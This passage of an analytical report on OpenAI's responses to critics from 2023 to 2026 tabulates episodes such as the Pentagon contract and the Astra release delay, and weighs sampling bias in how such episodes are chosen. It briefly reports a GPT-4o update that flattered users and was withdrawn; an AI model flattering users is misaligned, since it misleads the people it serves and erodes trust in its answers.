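| February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | The Midas Project | No concession | Nothing | Not applicable |
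| February 2026, Pentagon contract | Users and employees | 3 days | Limits on surveillance | Yes, as a contract term |
| August 2026, Astra | Nobody in particular | 1 day after the test results | Slower release and more monitoring | Delay ended, monitoring continued |
| September 2026, GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody in particular | Not applicable | Release canceled | The October release did not happen |

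OpenAI conceded to some complaints within a week in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so it did not become steadily slower to respond. The four quick concessions all followed complaints from users, employees or a family in court. When the complaint came mainly from AI safety specialists, as it did over the framework clause and GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI conceded little or nothing.

The best evidence that OpenAI did not simply become less sensitive to criticism comes from spring 2025. Between April 14 and May 5, it refused to publish a system card for GPT-4.1, loosened its Preparedness Framework, withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and agreed to leave its nonprofit in control. The company was equally commercial throughout. The main difference between the cases was who objected and what they could do to the company.

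The money and work a concession requires also explain some of the pattern. Restoring last week's version of a chatbot takes far less of both than giving a safety team a fifth of the company's computing power. But a system card for GPT-4.1 would also have required little money or work, and OpenAI still refused to publish one.

The critics who describe a decline are only partly right. OpenAI weakened its promises to people worried about catastrophe between 2023 and 2025, and some of its critics received subpoenas. Since August 2026 it has moved partly back toward what the people worried about catastrophe wanted, apparently more because of its own test results and a serious accident than because of their arguments.

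### How the choice of episodes can mislead

Accurate accounts of OpenAI could reach opposite conclusions, depending on which cases they include. GPT-2, the superalignment team, the framework clause and the subpoenas suggest a company that stopped caring about criticism, while the exit agreements, GPT-4o, the Pentagon amendment and Astra suggest one that corrects its mistakes within days.

Even the full table is a biased sample. Thirteen of its 14 episodes date from 2024 or later, when far more journalists were watching OpenAI. A small refusal in 2020 might have gone unreported, so the recent record would contain more refusals even if the company had not changed. Journalists also favor dramatic reversals and open fights, so the table would omit most of any cases in which a researcher complained privately and OpenAI either fixed the problem or ignored it.

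Departures are also misleading. Gizmodo compared leading safety work at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, a fictional band that keeps losing drummers. But lists of people who left rarely include those who joined, and OpenAI has grown enormously since 2023. To show that safety work shrank, a critic would need yearly figures for safety staff and their computing power, which OpenAI has not published.

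The response times also depend on the starting date, which an admirer or critic could choose to make OpenAI look more or less responsive. OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control less than two weeks after "Not For Private Gain" appeared, but more than four months after it first proposed ending that control.
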